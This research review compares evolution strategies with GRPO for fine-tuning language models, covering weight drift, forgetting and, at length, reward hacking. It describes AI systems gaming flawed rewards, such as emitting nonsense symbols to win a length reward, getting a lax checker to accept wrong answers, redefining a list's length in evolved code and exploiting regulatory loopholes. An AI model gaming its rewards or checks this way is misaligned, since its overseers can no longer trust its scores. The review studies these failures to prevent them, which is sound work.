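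### Predicted and measured distance

Hoy and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, which has 4.02 billion weights, with α = 0.00075, 30 copies and 100 updates per task. The formula gives each weight a variance of 0.00075² · 100/30, or a standard deviation of about 0.0014. Summed over all the weights, this gives a squared distance of about 7,540, or a distance of about 87.

They trained the model on four tasks in sequence and measured its distance from the original model after each one. The predictions in the table come from applying the formula to 100, 200, 300 and 400 updates.

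| After training on | ES, predicted | ES, measured | GRPO, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown | 86.8 | 87.3 | 1.00 |
| Mathematics | 122.8 | 122.8 | 1.15 |
| Chemistry | 150.4 | 150.0 | 1.65 |
| Yes-or-no reading questions | 173.7 | 173.0 | 1.84 |

The formula has no parameters to fit, so this is strong evidence that the walk accounts for nearly all of the distance. In a separate run of 500 updates, the squared distance grew linearly, 3.6% more slowly than predicted for Qwen and 2.4% faster for a Llama model with three billion weights. GRPO's distance levelled off within about 50 steps, but its learning rate was also falling, which would flatten the curve anyway.

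The exceptions were the weights of the normalisation layers, which rescale the signals inside the network and make up a tiny share of the model. In Llama, these weights moved quickly at first and then nearly stopped, as the theory predicts for directions that the reward constrains.

Since Hoy and colleagues set α to σ/2, the formula also implies that after 4N updates, or 120 with 30 copies, the centre has drifted as far as the noise moves a single copy. Unlike the copies, the centre carries its drift into the next update.

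Other researchers also found that ES moves the weights much farther than GRPO, but their ratios differ widely. Ba and colleagues measured 41 to 44 times GRPO's distance in four models, and Abdi and colleagues measured about a thousand times. Much of this disagreement probably comes from differences in GRPO's settings. With the settings of Qiu and colleagues, the formula predicts an ES distance of about 80 for the model that Abdi and colleagues trained for 500 updates, close to the 87 above. At a ratio of a thousand, GRPO would have moved that model only about 0.08, compared with 1.0 in the experiment of Hoy and colleagues.

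### Dense updates and connected solutions

A long distance can come from large changes to a few weights or small changes to many. Hoy and colleagues found that GRPO left about 88% of the weights within 0.00001 of their original values, while ES left only 2% to 4%. ES's changes to each weight matrix also spread over more independent directions. The stable rank, which measures the effective number of directions, was about 1,100 for ES and between 60 and 103 for GRPO.

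The two methods also moved the model in almost perpendicular directions. For Qwen, the cosine between their total weight changes was between 0.0001 and 0.0003, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. Two random directions in a space this large would typically have a cosine of about 0.000016, so the methods did share a small component. After training on Countdown, ES had moved only about 0.009 along GRPO's direction, while GRPO had moved 1.0. The two models were about equally accurate, so the gain did not require the exact weight changes that GRPO made.

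Hoy and colleagues then mixed the two trained models, using 25%, 50% and 75% of one and the rest of the other. Accuracy changed smoothly across the mixtures, and some were better than either trained model. A region of bad models between the two would have made accuracy fall. The result fits the theory, because two models that differ mainly in flat directions should have only good models between them. But the test used the tasks the models had trained on, and a direction that is flat for arithmetic puzzles can be steep for general knowledge.

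### What the models lost

Abdi and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on Countdown and tested it at intervals on HellaSwag, where a model chooses the most plausible continuation of an everyday scene. Under ES, Countdown accuracy stopped improving after about 200 updates, but HellaSwag accuracy kept falling and ended about 10% below its best value. Under GRPO, HellaSwag accuracy remained stable. The random walk would explain the continued decline under ES. If damage grows with the square of the distance, it grows in proportion to the number of updates, so three fifths of the damage in a run of 500 updates comes after update 200.

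The experiment covers one model, one training task and one test of older abilities. Hoy and colleagues tested more broadly, using MMLU for general knowledge and IFEval for following instructions. The table gives the percentage of correct answers after each stage of their sequence.

| After training on | MMLU, ES | MMLU, GRPO | IFEval, ES | IFEval, GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 77.5 | 77.5 | 79.7 | 79.7 |
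| Countdown | 77.0 | 77.0 | 80.0 | 80.6 |
| Mathematics | 76.2 | 77.5 | 82.6 | 80.6 |
| Chemistry | 74.6 | 78.0 | 82.3 | 81.7 |
| Reading questions | 73.8 | 78.3 | 81.9 | 78.4 |

MMLU fell by 3.7 points under ES and rose by 0.8 under GRPO, while IFEval rose by 2.2 under ES and fell by 1.3 under GRPO. MMLU has 14,042 questions, so the choice of questions alone is very unlikely to explain a drop of 3.7 points. A change in how the model writes its answers is also unlikely to explain the drop, because the largest one came after chemistry, where the researchers extracted answers in the same way. IFEval has only 541 prompts, so differences of one or two points could easily be chance.

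The model trained with ES also lost some of what it had just learned. Over three runs with ES, Countdown accuracy averaged 74.5% after Countdown training and 64.9% after the other three tasks, with large differences between runs. Under GRPO, accuracy went from 69.2% to 70.5%. In a single run with Llama, it fell from 37.4% to 20.3% under ES and rose from 37.8% to 40.3% under GRPO. But ES also raised accuracy on some tasks before training on them, including a gain of almost six points in chemistry.

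KL divergence, which measures how far a model's output probabilities have moved, can reveal changes that accuracy misses. Qiu and colleagues reported low KL for ES in a single-task experiment, and *Beyond the Best Guess* cites similar evidence for the task being trained. Hoy and colleagues also found that after training on Countdown, KL on Countdown problems was lower under ES (0.21) than under GRPO (0.38). But ES changed the model's outputs more on other tasks. After training on mathematics, KL on chemistry questions averaged 0.62 under ES and 0.01 under GRPO.

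The average change on the other tasks, relative to the change on the trained task, was 0.53 for ES and 0.23 for GRPO. The averages are over three random seeds, with standard deviations of 0.41 and 0.11, so the size of the difference is very uncertain. GRPO also drifted badly with one seed, when chemistry training changed its answers to the reading questions by 4.4, compared with a median of 0.04.

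### Distance and direction

Abdi and colleagues attribute the forgetting to the size and density of the weight changes, but their evidence is that the forgetting and the changes grew during the same run. Hoy and colleagues tested the link more directly by moving a model different distances along the total weight change from ES, the total change from GRPO, and random directions. General abilities declined similarly along the ES and random directions but faster along the GRPO direction, which suggests that ES does more damage because it moves the weights further.

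*Why Zeroth-Order Adaptation May Forget Less* (Shu, Mu and Dai, 2026), a theoretical paper, explains the difference in damage per unit of distance by comparing a gradient step with an ES-like step of the same expected squared length. The damage depends on how sharply the loss on older tasks curves in the direction of the step. With billions of weights and few random directions, the curvature along the ES-like step is almost exactly the average over all weights. The ES-like step therefore causes less forgetting than the gradient step if the curvature along the gradient is above that average, and more if it is below.

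Comparing steps of equal length favors ES. According to the paper's formula, an ES-like step with 30 random directions and four billion weights makes only about 1/12,000 as much progress on the new task as a gradient step of the same length. On Countdown, ES travelled 87 times as far as GRPO. If damage grows with the square of the distance, ES does less damage than GRPO only if the curvature along GRPO's path is more than about 7,600 times the average.

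### Large movement without much forgetting

Ba and colleagues found little forgetting even though ES had moved their models' weights more than 40 times as far as GRPO had. They trained three models on the grade-school math problems in GSM8K and tested them on five other tasks, including science questions and programming. The table shows the average change across those five tasks in percentage points. Under "Any of 32", a question is solved if at least one of 32 sampled answers is correct.

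| Model | ES, one answer | GRPO, one answer | ES, any of 32 | GRPO, any of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | +0.1 | +0.7 | +0.8 | −0.1 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | +1.5 | +2.3 | +2.2 | −1.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.5 | +0.9 | +0.2 | −1.6 |

ES did better than GRPO with 32 answers and slightly worse with one. The largest loss under ES was half a point. Ba and colleagues suspect that Abdi and colleagues' model overfitted its 200 training problems. This is plausible, and Hoy and colleagues also trained on 200 problems per task. But the experiments also differ in training task, length and benchmarks, so they don't isolate the effect of the training set. The results show that distance alone doesn't determine how much a model forgets.

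In *Overcoming Forgetting in LLM Fine-Tuning with Evolution Strategies*, Schweighofer, Hayes and colleagues (2026) also dispute whether "forgetting" is the right word. Their laboratory's summary, *Preventing Forgetting in LLM Training with Evolution Strategies*, reports that accuracy on earlier tasks often recovers as ES training continues, and that reinforcement learning can cause similar drift. The recovery is hard to explain by distance alone, because a random walk in billions of dimensions almost never returns towards its start. Recovery would make more sense if much of the lost accuracy depended on a few directions, along which the centre can move back.

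### Shortening the walk

The formula shows how each training setting should affect the drift. The useful movement is at most about α per update while the reward still has a slope (calculated in the previous section). The table shows both rules applied to the Countdown run of Hoy and colleagues.

| Change in settings | Distance | Useful movement, at most | Copies evaluated |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87 | 0.075 | 3,000 |
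| 120 copies per update | 43 | 0.075 | 12,000 |
| 25 updates | 43 | 0.019 | 750 |
| Half the learning rate | 43 | 0.038 | 3,000 |
| Half the learning rate, 200 updates | 61 | 0.075 | 6,000 |

For a given amount of useful movement, the squared distance is inversely proportional to the total number of copies evaluated. Doubling the population therefore helps as much as taking twice as many steps of half the length. Neither can bring ES close to GRPO, since a distance of 1.0 would take about 226,000 copies per update. Stopping once task performance stops improving loses nothing, because later updates add only drift.

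The best direct evidence is for shorter training. When Hoy and colleagues used 300 updates per task instead of 100, accuracy on earlier tasks fell sharply as the sequence went on. The evidence on population size is weaker. Abdi and colleagues used only 30 copies and expect more copies to make their results more stable. Ba and colleagues compared the training reward of populations of 8 to 64, but not their forgetting.

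Another approach is to reduce d, the number of directions in which the weights can change. *Hyper-ES* first runs several very short GRPO trainings on different parts of the data. It then freezes the resulting weight changes and uses CMA-ES to search only over ways of combining them. For a model with half a billion weights, this means searching over 960 numbers. The method beat ordinary GRPO by up to one point on mathematics, but mathematics scores don't show whether it protects other abilities. The GRPO runs also need backpropagation, which evolutionary search otherwise avoids.

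A user could also undo part of the drift afterwards. Ba and colleagues reset all weights that had changed by no more than a chosen threshold, and accuracy on the training task stayed broadly stable until they had removed most of the changes. They conclude that the gains depend on a small set of larger changes, but most of those may be large by chance. In their Llama model, 78% of the changes were below 0.001. If the changes followed a bell curve, about 93% would then be below 0.0015, close to the 92.6% they measured. Resetting the small changes shortened the total distance by only 38%, so a lot of random movement probably remained.

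### Drift is different from reward hacking

In reward hacking, the policy gains reward by doing something the designer doesn't want. For example, a robot that earns points for every metre it drives may circle the room instead of going to the door. The robot that stops avoiding carts, however, gains nothing from the change, because its reward contains no information about carts.

The two problems therefore respond differently to the same changes. Replacing all rewards with random numbers would eliminate hacking, but the random walk would continue at the same speed. A larger population reduces drift, but it also leads more reliably to a hack if the reward favours one. Adding a few carts to the training room would make the rear-sensor weights matter again and limit their drift, but it would not stop a robot from circling for points.

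A model can lose an ability through drift, but also because the reward favoured the change. For example, a model that learns to give very short answers because they score well may get worse at explaining its reasoning. Either cause can lower the score on another benchmark, so it helps to check whether the training reward was still rising. In Abdi and colleagues' run, the reward had largely stopped rising while HellaSwag accuracy continued to fall.

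## Evolution and policy gradients on a misspecified reward

ES and policy gradients both optimize a flawed reward, and either may train a robot to circle the room for points instead of going to the door. Qiu and colleagues report that ES is less prone to such failures than GRPO when fine-tuning language models, based on a single experiment with one proxy reward. Evolutionary methods have also exploited flawed rewards many times, though mostly in settings where nobody ran a policy gradient for comparison.

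### Which proxies are hackable

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, distinguish the true reward, which captures what the designer wants, from the proxy that training uses. Let J_true(π) and J_proxy(π) be a policy's expected returns under the two rewards. The pair is hackable if there are two policies π and π′ with

J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′).

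Moving from π to π′ then improves the proxy and makes the real result worse. If no such policies exist, the pair is unhackable.

In their example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and the owner values each clean room at 1 point. A proxy that gives 1 point each for the attic and bedroom and none for the kitchen is unhackable, because a robot with a higher proxy score never cleans fewer rooms. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it scores a robot that cleans only the attic above one that cleans both other rooms.

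Unhackable proxies are very rare. If policies may choose actions with any probabilities, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is constant. This is because expected return is a linear function of how often the policy takes each action in each state. When two linear functions slope in different directions, some step always raises one and lowers the other. Any finite set of policies allows less trivial unhackable pairs of rewards, but a designer's proxy and the true reward need not form such a pair.

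The definition doesn't depend on how training moves from one policy to the next. Replacing GRPO with ES can therefore change how likely training is to reach the policies where the proxy and true reward disagree, but it doesn't make a hackable proxy safe.

In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) define reward hacking relative to a base policy, such as a language model before fine-tuning. The proxy correlates with the true reward in the situations and actions the base policy produces, and hacking occurs when optimisation breaks this correlation. They prove that keeping the new policy close to the base policy can prevent hacking, which is the usual argument for a KL penalty.

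### More capable learners, more hacking

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) wrote nine flawed proxy rewards for four simulated tasks. They trained networks of very different sizes on these rewards, using three gradient-based methods (PPO, SAC and IMPALA).

| Task | Proxies | True reward fell | Fell suddenly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control | 4 | 3 | 3 |
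| Epidemic policy | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Atari game Riverraid | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Insulin dosing | 1 | 1 | 0 |

In one traffic task, the learner controlled a car joining a motorway. The designer wanted short journeys, but the proxy reward was the average speed of all cars. Small networks learned to merge, which slowed the other cars slightly. Networks beyond a certain size learned to stop the car on the ramp, so the many cars on the motorway kept their speed but the stopped car never finished its journey. The proxy rose and the true reward dropped sharply, and the results from smaller networks gave little indication that this would happen.

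In most of the nine cases, proxy and true reward were strongly correlated, so a high initial correlation does little to prevent reward hacking. The results also make methods harder to compare, because if ES makes less progress on the proxy than a policy gradient does, it may hack less simply because it is the weaker optimiser.

Language models trained with GRPO have since shown the same failure. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), an automatic checker accepted some wrong answers. After GRPO training on only 320 sampled responses, the checker accepted 99.4% of test answers, up from 69.5%, while the share of correct answers fell from 30.5% to 2.2%. This happened in all five runs. The model already produced wrong answers that the checker accepted before GRPO began, and they made up more than half of all accepted answers.

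Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning creates hacks or only inherits them. *Wrong the Same Way* (Li, Pandey and Chen, 2026) starts from the known result that the best policy under a KL penalty multiplies the base model's probability of each response by a factor that depends only on the reward. If the base model gives the right answer 30% of the time and an equally rewarded wrong answer 10% of the time, the ratio stays at three to one however strong the penalty is, so the penalty preserves the hack's share of the rewarded answers.

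Actual training departs from this ideal because all prompts share the same weights. Li and colleagues trained a tiny model on 64 multiplication problems and varied the number of problems on which a particular wrong answer earned reward. At the start, 12.8% of rewarded answers were wrong. When each wrong answer earned reward on only one problem, training reduced this share to 2.5%, because the same answer was penalised on the other 63. When it earned reward on all 64, the share ended at 16.0% on average, with large differences between runs. At the next higher learning rate, the share rose by 60 percentage points. They tested only gradient methods, but ES also changes shared weights, so an error rewarded on many problems may spread there too.

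A KL penalty can also remove most of the benefit of training. In the coding experiments of *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026), GRPO without a penalty reached a hacking rate of 49.8%. A strong penalty suppressed the hacking but left accuracy within three points of the untrained model's. A method that avoided hacks without a penalty would therefore be valuable. However, *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026), which adapts an older set of grid-world safety tests to language models, concludes that hacking is a structural result of optimising proxies with capable models, and that better exploration and credit assignment, the two things ES changes, are unlikely to stop it on their own.

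### A reward for length alone

Qiu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to answer questions briefly. The reward was

R = −|len(y) − len(s)|,

where y is the model's answer, s is the shortest correct answer, and len counts characters. The reward ignores what the answer means. For the question "What is the capital of France?", "Milan" earns the maximum of 0, while "The capital is Paris." earns −16. If the designer wants short, correct answers, this proxy is clearly hackable.

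The training set had two prompts, an addition problem and a question about whether penguins can fly. ES and GRPO each generated 60,000 responses, 30 per prompt at each of 1,000 updates. The researchers tried GRPO with 11 KL penalties from 0 to 1, and ES with three noise scales and no penalty, and ran each setting with four random seeds. They then sampled 20 answers to each of eight new questions and measured the reward and the KL divergence from the original model.

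The table shows the settings with an average reward above 0.85. These scores are positive and peak near 1, so they must come from a rescaled version of the formula. The plus-or-minus values are standard deviations across runs.

| Method | KL penalty | σ | Reward | KL divergence | Nonsense answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0 | – | 0.867 ± 0.054 | 0.861 ± 0.614 | In some runs |
| GRPO | 0.01 | – | 0.871 ± 0.060 | 1.354 ± 0.873 | In some runs |
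| GRPO | 0.0167 | – | 0.911 ± 0.038 | 1.591 ± 0.811 | None |
| GRPO | 0.0464 | – | 0.881 ± 0.062 | 1.384 ± 1.187 | None |
| ES | none | 0.001 | 0.889 ± 0.004 | 0.274 ± 0.096 | None |
| ES | none | 0.0015 | 0.919 ± 0.008 | 0.813 ± 0.212 | None |

With a penalty of 0 or 0.01, GRPO sometimes produced short strings of meaningless symbols. The averages exclude those runs, so the first two rows make GRPO look better than it was. Higher penalties prevented such output. ES never produced it, although it had no penalty and its rewards were just as high. ES was also far more consistent from run to run.

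GRPO with a penalty of 0.0167 got nearly the same reward as the better ES setting, also without producing nonsense, but with about twice the KL divergence. The practical advantage of ES in this experiment is that it required no search for the right penalty, which looks difficult. The researchers spaced the penalties evenly on a logarithmic scale, so they must have tried one of about 0.028. The table includes the penalties on either side of it but not that one, presumably because its average reward fell below the cut-off. At learning rates of 2 or 3 millionths, instead of the 5 millionths used here, GRPO hardly shortened the answers at all.

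Four runs per setting are too few to estimate how often a method hacks the reward. Two equally prone methods would produce a split as uneven as three hacked runs out of four for GRPO and none for ES about 14% of the time. The eight clean ES runs across the two settings in the table are still compatible with a hacking rate of up to 31%. The comparison also measures reward and KL divergence instead of correctness. Nonsense symbols are easy to spot, but a short wrong answer such as "Milan" would pass as concise.

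### Does a hack survive averaging?

Qiu and colleagues' main explanation is that ES optimises a distribution of policies, while reinforcement learning optimises a single one. They argue that policies close to a hacked one usually score poorly, so the hacked policy does badly on the smoothed objective.

This depends on the width of the hack's peak. In the earlier example with two peaks, averaging over wide noise lowered the tall, narrow peak below the low, wide one. If the narrow peak is the hack, ES then favors the intended solution. But if the hack is as wide as the intended solution, it remains the higher of the two after averaging, and ES favors the hack. This is probably true of the robot that drives in circles, since almost any weights that turn one wheel faster than the other produce circling, while reaching the door takes much finer control.

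An old experiment by Richard Watson and Sevan Ficici shows how large such a difference can be. They evolved two-wheeled robots to drive towards a light, expecting the textbook solution, in which the robot corrects its course with slight turns left and right. Many robots spun towards the light instead. A very large part of the search space produced spinning, while the textbook solution needed a delicate balance of weights. Spinning was a legitimate solution here, and even more robust than the textbook one, but a reward hack could also take up more of the search space than the intended solution.

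ES doesn't need the policies near its current one to score well. In experiments by Dailey and colleagues, the central policy kept improving even though nearly every perturbed copy scored worse than it did. This process doesn't depend on whether the reward is correct.

A commenter on the forum post *replacing rl w parameter based evolutionary strategies* raised a similar doubt. The commenter first argued that ES and policy gradients estimate the same quantity and hack equally often. They then accepted that larger noise should favour wider regions, but still doubted that this would reduce hacking in general. This doubt seems right, because although averaging should suppress fragile hacks, there is no general reason to expect hacks to be fragile.

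### Single tokens and lasting habits

Qiu and colleagues also blame the way reinforcement learning explores. GRPO samples every token at random, so it eventually samples one that exploits the reward. Suppose the original model answers with only a meaningless symbol once in 10,000 responses. Over 60,000 responses, this would happen about six times even if training never made it more likely. If the other 29 responses in the group score alike, the one with the symbol scores about 5.4 standard deviations above the group average. GRPO then makes the symbol more likely, so the model produces it again sooner.

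In the ES runs, each perturbed model chose its most probable token at each step, so a symbol with a probability of one in 10,000 appeared only if a perturbation made it the most probable choice. This is a good explanation of the nonsense symbols, perhaps the most convincing of the three. But it depends as much on the decoding method as on evolution, because ES can also score perturbed models on randomly sampled responses.

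It also predicts that ES would do worse on other hacks. Weight noise can find a robot policy that holds a door handle down for 20 steps, and it can also find one that circles for the whole episode, or a language model that opens every answer with the phrase a flawed judge likes.

Some hacks need several steps, such as blocking a camera before pushing two boxes into a hole. If the early steps bring no reward, these hacks are rare coordinated solutions, and both methods may miss them. Missing such a hack does not show that ES tends to avoid hacks, since it would also miss an equally complicated legitimate solution.

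### Closeness to the original model

ES may also have avoided producing nonsense because it stayed close to the original model. Its KL divergence from that model was low even without a KL penalty, and Laidlaw and colleagues' theory supports staying close to the original model as a defence against reward hacking.

The model's weights moved far even though its outputs changed little. The random-walk formula for ES gives a distance of about 240 for the run with σ = 0.001, nearly three times the distance in Hoy and colleagues' Countdown run. When they trained on tasks in sequence, this kind of movement eventually changed outputs on tasks outside the current reward, so low divergence on eight simple questions is weak evidence about the rest of the model's behavior. Divergence also tripled when σ and the learning rate rose by half, so it is not a fixed property of ES.

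A hack can also be close to the original model. If the model already exploits a flaw in half of its responses, a new model that always exploits it has a KL divergence of only ln 2, or about 0.69. A new model that always shows an honest skill found in one out of 100 of the original's responses has a divergence of ln 100, or about 4.6. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) compares hacking through weight updates, selection among outputs and revised prompts, and reaches the same conclusion more formally. Distance from the original model limits the gap between the evaluator's score and the true objective, but it cannot be used to rank the methods by vulnerability, because the outcome also depends on where the evaluator makes mistakes.

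The experiment gives little support to this explanation. With a penalty of 0, the GRPO runs that did not hack had an average divergence of 0.861, almost the same as the 0.813 for ES with wide noise.

### Evolved solutions that exploited their evaluators

Researchers in evolutionary computation have known about hacking for decades. Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018), in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, collected 32 anecdotes from their field, many of them about flawed fitness functions or simulators:

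- Karl Sims rewarded simulated creatures for their average speed over the ground, hoping that they would learn to walk. The search produced tall, rigid creatures that fell over.
- Another researcher rewarded jumping, measured by how far a creature's lowest block rose from the ground. The winners were long poles that toppled head first and swung their feet into the air.
- A program-repair system, GenProg, had to make its output match the contents of certain files. One evolved program deleted the files, and the test then gave full marks to that program and all its competitors.
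- Robert Feldt evolved a controller to brake aircraft gently on a carrier. Some controllers applied a force so large that the number overflowed to zero, which the simulator scored as a perfectly soft landing.

The researchers say that a loophole is often functionally simpler than the intended solution. This matters for the argument about averaging because a simpler solution may well occupy a larger region of the search space.

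Most of these systems evolved bodies, programs or designs. The Atari game Q*bert is a more relevant example because Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018), in *Back to Basics*, used an evolution strategy to train a policy network with 1.7 million weights. In one of three runs, the policy found a previously unknown bug. After it completed the first level in a particular way, the game failed to advance, the platforms blinked, and points kept accumulating. Its best games scored nearly a million points, compared with a previous record of around 24,000. In another exploit, the player baited an enemy into jumping off the platform with it and scored points for the kill. It could do this repeatedly because the game did not count the jump as losing a life.

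The unknown bug also shows that a hack can survive selection without being robust, since the policy that exploited it still got a low score in 22 of 30 test games. In each generation, the algorithm scored 798 perturbed copies of the policy and averaged only the best 50, giving the most weight to the top few, so most copies could score badly without affecting the update. The version of ES that Salimans and colleagues introduced uses all the copies. Chrabaszcz and colleagues also ran that version three times on Q*bert, and its scores stayed below 13,000. However, one success in three runs against none in three is too little evidence to tell which version hacks more.

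Newer cases come from AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's system for improving computer programs. A language model proposes changes to a program, an evaluation function scores the result, and the system builds on what scored well. Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *Intentmaking and Sensemaking*, followed 11 mathematicians who ran more than 2,300 experiments with it over three months. They call reward hacking "a frequent failure pattern". One program defined its own list type and redefined its length. A user said that runs that seemed to be going well were often cheating. The system could not edit the evaluation function, and a second model checked each experiment for known loopholes before it began, but new hacks still appeared.

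AlphaEvolve evolves code without changing the language model's weights. It has no equivalent of averaging over noisy weights, and its mutations come from a model with extensive programming knowledge. Its hacks are therefore evidence about the effects of selecting high scores from many attempts. If one program in 10,000 exploits a flaw, a run that generates 30,000 programs has a 95% chance of producing at least one, and selection will then favour it. A genetic algorithm that always keeps its best individual has the same weakness. Population-based training adds another weakness, because its outer selection can reveal incentives that the designer hid from the individual learners.

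None of these reports gives a hacking rate. Lehman, Clune and colleagues asked for surprising stories and chose the best from 90 submissions, so runs in which nothing odd happened are missing. Bäuerle and colleagues counted experiments but not hacks. Neither group ran a policy gradient on the same flawed rewards. Gradient learners also find simulator bugs. Some of Pan and colleagues' Riverraid agents, for example, learned to stop the plane at the start of a level while still collecting reward for staying alive. The evolutionary cases show that evolution can hack a reward, but not whether it does so more or less often than a policy gradient. *Evolutionary Computation and AI Safety* (2019) treats hacking in both fields as one problem, and notes that in practice people usually solve it by correcting the fitness function and rerunning the search.

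### The closest newer comparison

No later experiment seems to have tested both ES and a policy gradient, each applied to policy weights, on the same set of flawed rewards. Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) come closest in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*. They rebuilt 32 real regulations as simulated environments, leaving out the amendments that had closed known loopholes. A language model proposed strategies, and a simulator scored them. Each time a strategy exploited a loophole, the researchers added a rule against it, so any further exploit had to use a different loophole.

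All methods had the same number of attempts. Reinforcement learning updated the model's weights with a variant of GRPO. EvoPrompt, the evolutionary method, left the weights frozen and used a language model to recombine and mutate a population of texts. The table shows the percentage of known loopholes that each method found and the percentage of its strategies that matched a known loophole.

| Method | Found with the first strategy | Found in the whole run | Strategies that matched |
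|---|---|---|---|
| One large batch of samples, no iteration | 33.75 | 53.75 | 84.34 |
| EvoPrompt | 43.44 | 53.44 | 78.73 |
| Reinforcement learning | 44.37 | 61.25 | 90.85 |

Reinforcement learning found more loopholes overall, but the two iterative methods did about equally well on the first one. EvoPrompt's later strategies also tended to be less feasible. Liu and colleagues attribute the gap to the weight updates, which let the model build on each closed loophole. Their result fits the idea that policy gradients are more effective at reward hacking, but they compared trained weights with evolved text. ES also updates weights, so it could have the same advantage.

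### Smoothing without evolution

If averaging over nearby policies prevents some hacks, favouring flat regions should also help a gradient learner. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* tests this by adding a penalty on the squared length of the policy gradient. The method needs no population because it estimates the penalty's effect by computing a second gradient at slightly shifted weights.

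The theory behind it assumes that the true reward changes slowly, by at most L per unit of distance between two responses. Take two responses at most δ apart whose proxy rewards differ by more than K, where K is larger than Lδ. The true reward can't differ that much, so the proxy must be wrong about the pair. Let P be the probability that the policy produces such a pair, and let s(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). The proxy's excess error in predicting preferences is then at least

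2 · (s(K) − s(Lδ))² · P.

With K = 3, Lδ = 0.5 and P = 0.1, this is about 0.022. A policy on a flat maximum produces fewer such pairs, which reduces this source of error. The proof covers continuous actions, so applying it to text requires a measure of how similar two responses are in meaning.

In one experiment, a small model learned grade-school mathematics from the judgments of a larger model that had the correct answers. The policy gradient grew suddenly when the small model began to exploit errors in the larger model's judgments, and its true performance collapsed. Regularisation prevented this, and it outperformed a KL penalty in a range of other experiments. The researchers acknowledge that they don't show whether regularisation keeps a model out of regions that are flat but wrong.

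Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, may have found such a region. They trained a three-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems whose prompts contained a loophole, then measured its true reward on prompts without one. They compared ordinary reinforcement learning with gradient regularisation and with SAM, another method that favours flat regions. Their own method trains the model briefly on clean examples, finds the main directions in which its weights change, and restricts all later updates to those directions.

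| Method | Peak true reward | After one pass through the data | After two passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 0.505 | 0.190 | 0.00 |
| Gradient regularisation | 0.509 | 0.39 | 0.00 |
| SAM | 0.525 | 0.44 | 0.00 |
| Restricted to 1 direction | 0.522 | 0.516 | 0.514 |
| Restricted to 5 directions | 0.530 | 0.518 | 0.529 |
| Restricted to 10 directions | 0.541 | 0.532 | 0.510 |

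Both flatness methods delayed the reward hacking, but by the end of the second pass both had lost all of the true reward. Restricting the updates preserved the true reward. Deng and colleagues describe the study as preliminary, and their method needs clean examples, which a designer with a flawed reward may not have.

The two results are compatible if the hacks differed in how well they survive small changes to the weights. An unusual format that confuses a judge may stop working after one such change, while using a loophole in the prompt may be a simple, general skill that survives most of them. Neither paper measured this directly.

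This suggests that any protection ES offers comes from smoothing, which gradient learners can also have, and that it works against only some hacks. ES has no counterpart to the restriction that worked best. It spreads its changes over far more directions than GRPO does, and nothing keeps the useful part of an update within directions learned from clean data.

### What a fair test would need

A direct test would train the same model on the same flawed rewards with ES and with a policy gradient. The rewards should allow several kinds of hacks, because the explanations make different predictions about them.

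| Hack | If averaging protects ES | If token sampling causes the difference |
|---|---|---|
| One rare token, fragile | ES hacks less | ES hacks less |
| One rare token, robust | No difference | ES hacks less |
| A habit throughout the response, fragile | ES hacks less | ES hacks as much or more |
| A habit throughout the response, robust | No difference | ES hacks as much or more |

A hack is "fragile" here if small changes to the weights destroy it. The researchers could measure this by adding noise to a hacked model's weights and checking whether it still hacks. The nonsense symbols in the conciseness experiment belong in one of the first two rows, so the experiment could not separate averaging from token sampling. At least one reward should also have a hack that takes several different steps.

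Comparing the methods after the same number of updates would favour whichever learns more slowly. The researchers should instead compare true reward at equal levels of proxy reward, and train until both methods stop improving on the proxy. The proxy rewards in Qiu and colleagues' table are fairly close, which is one of the experiment's strengths. The true reward should measure correctness directly, because KL divergence can be low for a model that exploits the proxy and high for one that does not.

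The policy gradient needs careful tuning, since GRPO's settings probably decided which method won on Countdown. The versions tested should include one with a KL penalty and one with gradient regularisation. ES should run at several noise scales σ, with both sampled and most-probable tokens. If averaging is responsible, fragile hacks should become rarer as σ grows. A policy gradient that explores with weight noise but still updates by backpropagation would help separate the effect of exploration from that of the ES update.

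The test also needs roughly 20 to 25 runs per method for each reward to tell a hacking rate of 50% from one of 10% with reasonable confidence. That is about five times as many as Qiu and colleagues had. Using models much smaller than seven billion weights would make this practical. Part of the test would be worth repeating with larger models, because some of the hacks Pan and colleagues found appeared only once the network was big enough.
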